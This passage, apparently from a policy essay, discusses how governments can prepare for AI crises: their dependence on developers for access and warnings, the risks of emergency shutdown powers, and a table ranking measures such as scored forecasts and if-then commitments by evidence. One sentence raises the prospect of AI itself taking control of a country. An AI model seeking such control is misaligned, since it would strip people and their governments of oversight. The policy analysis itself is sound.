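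Several measures would make governments more dependent on the companies that give the warnings. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath test and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Wilkinson and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the response to a crisis, partly because the institutes have agreements with developers. An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models has a reason not to offend it, so a legal right of access and public funding would be safer.

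Emergency powers carry a risk specific to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country before AI could do so itself. An official who could order every rival's models to shut down, while the government's own kept running, would have a considerable advantage in taking control. Courts and legislators should be able to reverse such an order quickly.

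### Ranking the measures by evidence

The table ranks the measures by how strongly the evidence suggests that they help.

| Measure | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Randomised experiments in a large tournament | Strong for accuracy, weak for getting officials to act |
| If-then commitments | Randomised trial of flood aid | Fairly strong with outside triggers, weak when developers set their own |
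| Standing budgets | Flood schemes that combined money with triggers | Moderate, because the effects are hard to separate |
| Protected dissent | Laboratory experiments and company records | Moderate |
| Exercises with named owners | Before-and-after study in a hospital | Moderate for common emergencies, weak for rare ones |
| Pre-drafted agreements | A few historical cases | Weak |
| Capability-based planning | Long use by governments and one small pilot | No evidence here on results |
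| Emergency powers with expiry dates | Comparison of national constitutions | Mixed, with some evidence of harm |

The ranking isn't an order of priority, because the measures differ so much in expense and risk. A government can draft an agreement or list its missing capabilities for the price of a few salaries, and it loses little if the work proves useless. Emergency powers could do serious damage, so they need better evidence or much stronger safeguards. Scored forecasts are cheap and well tested, but a government that adopted only those would get more accurate warnings and might still fail to act on them.
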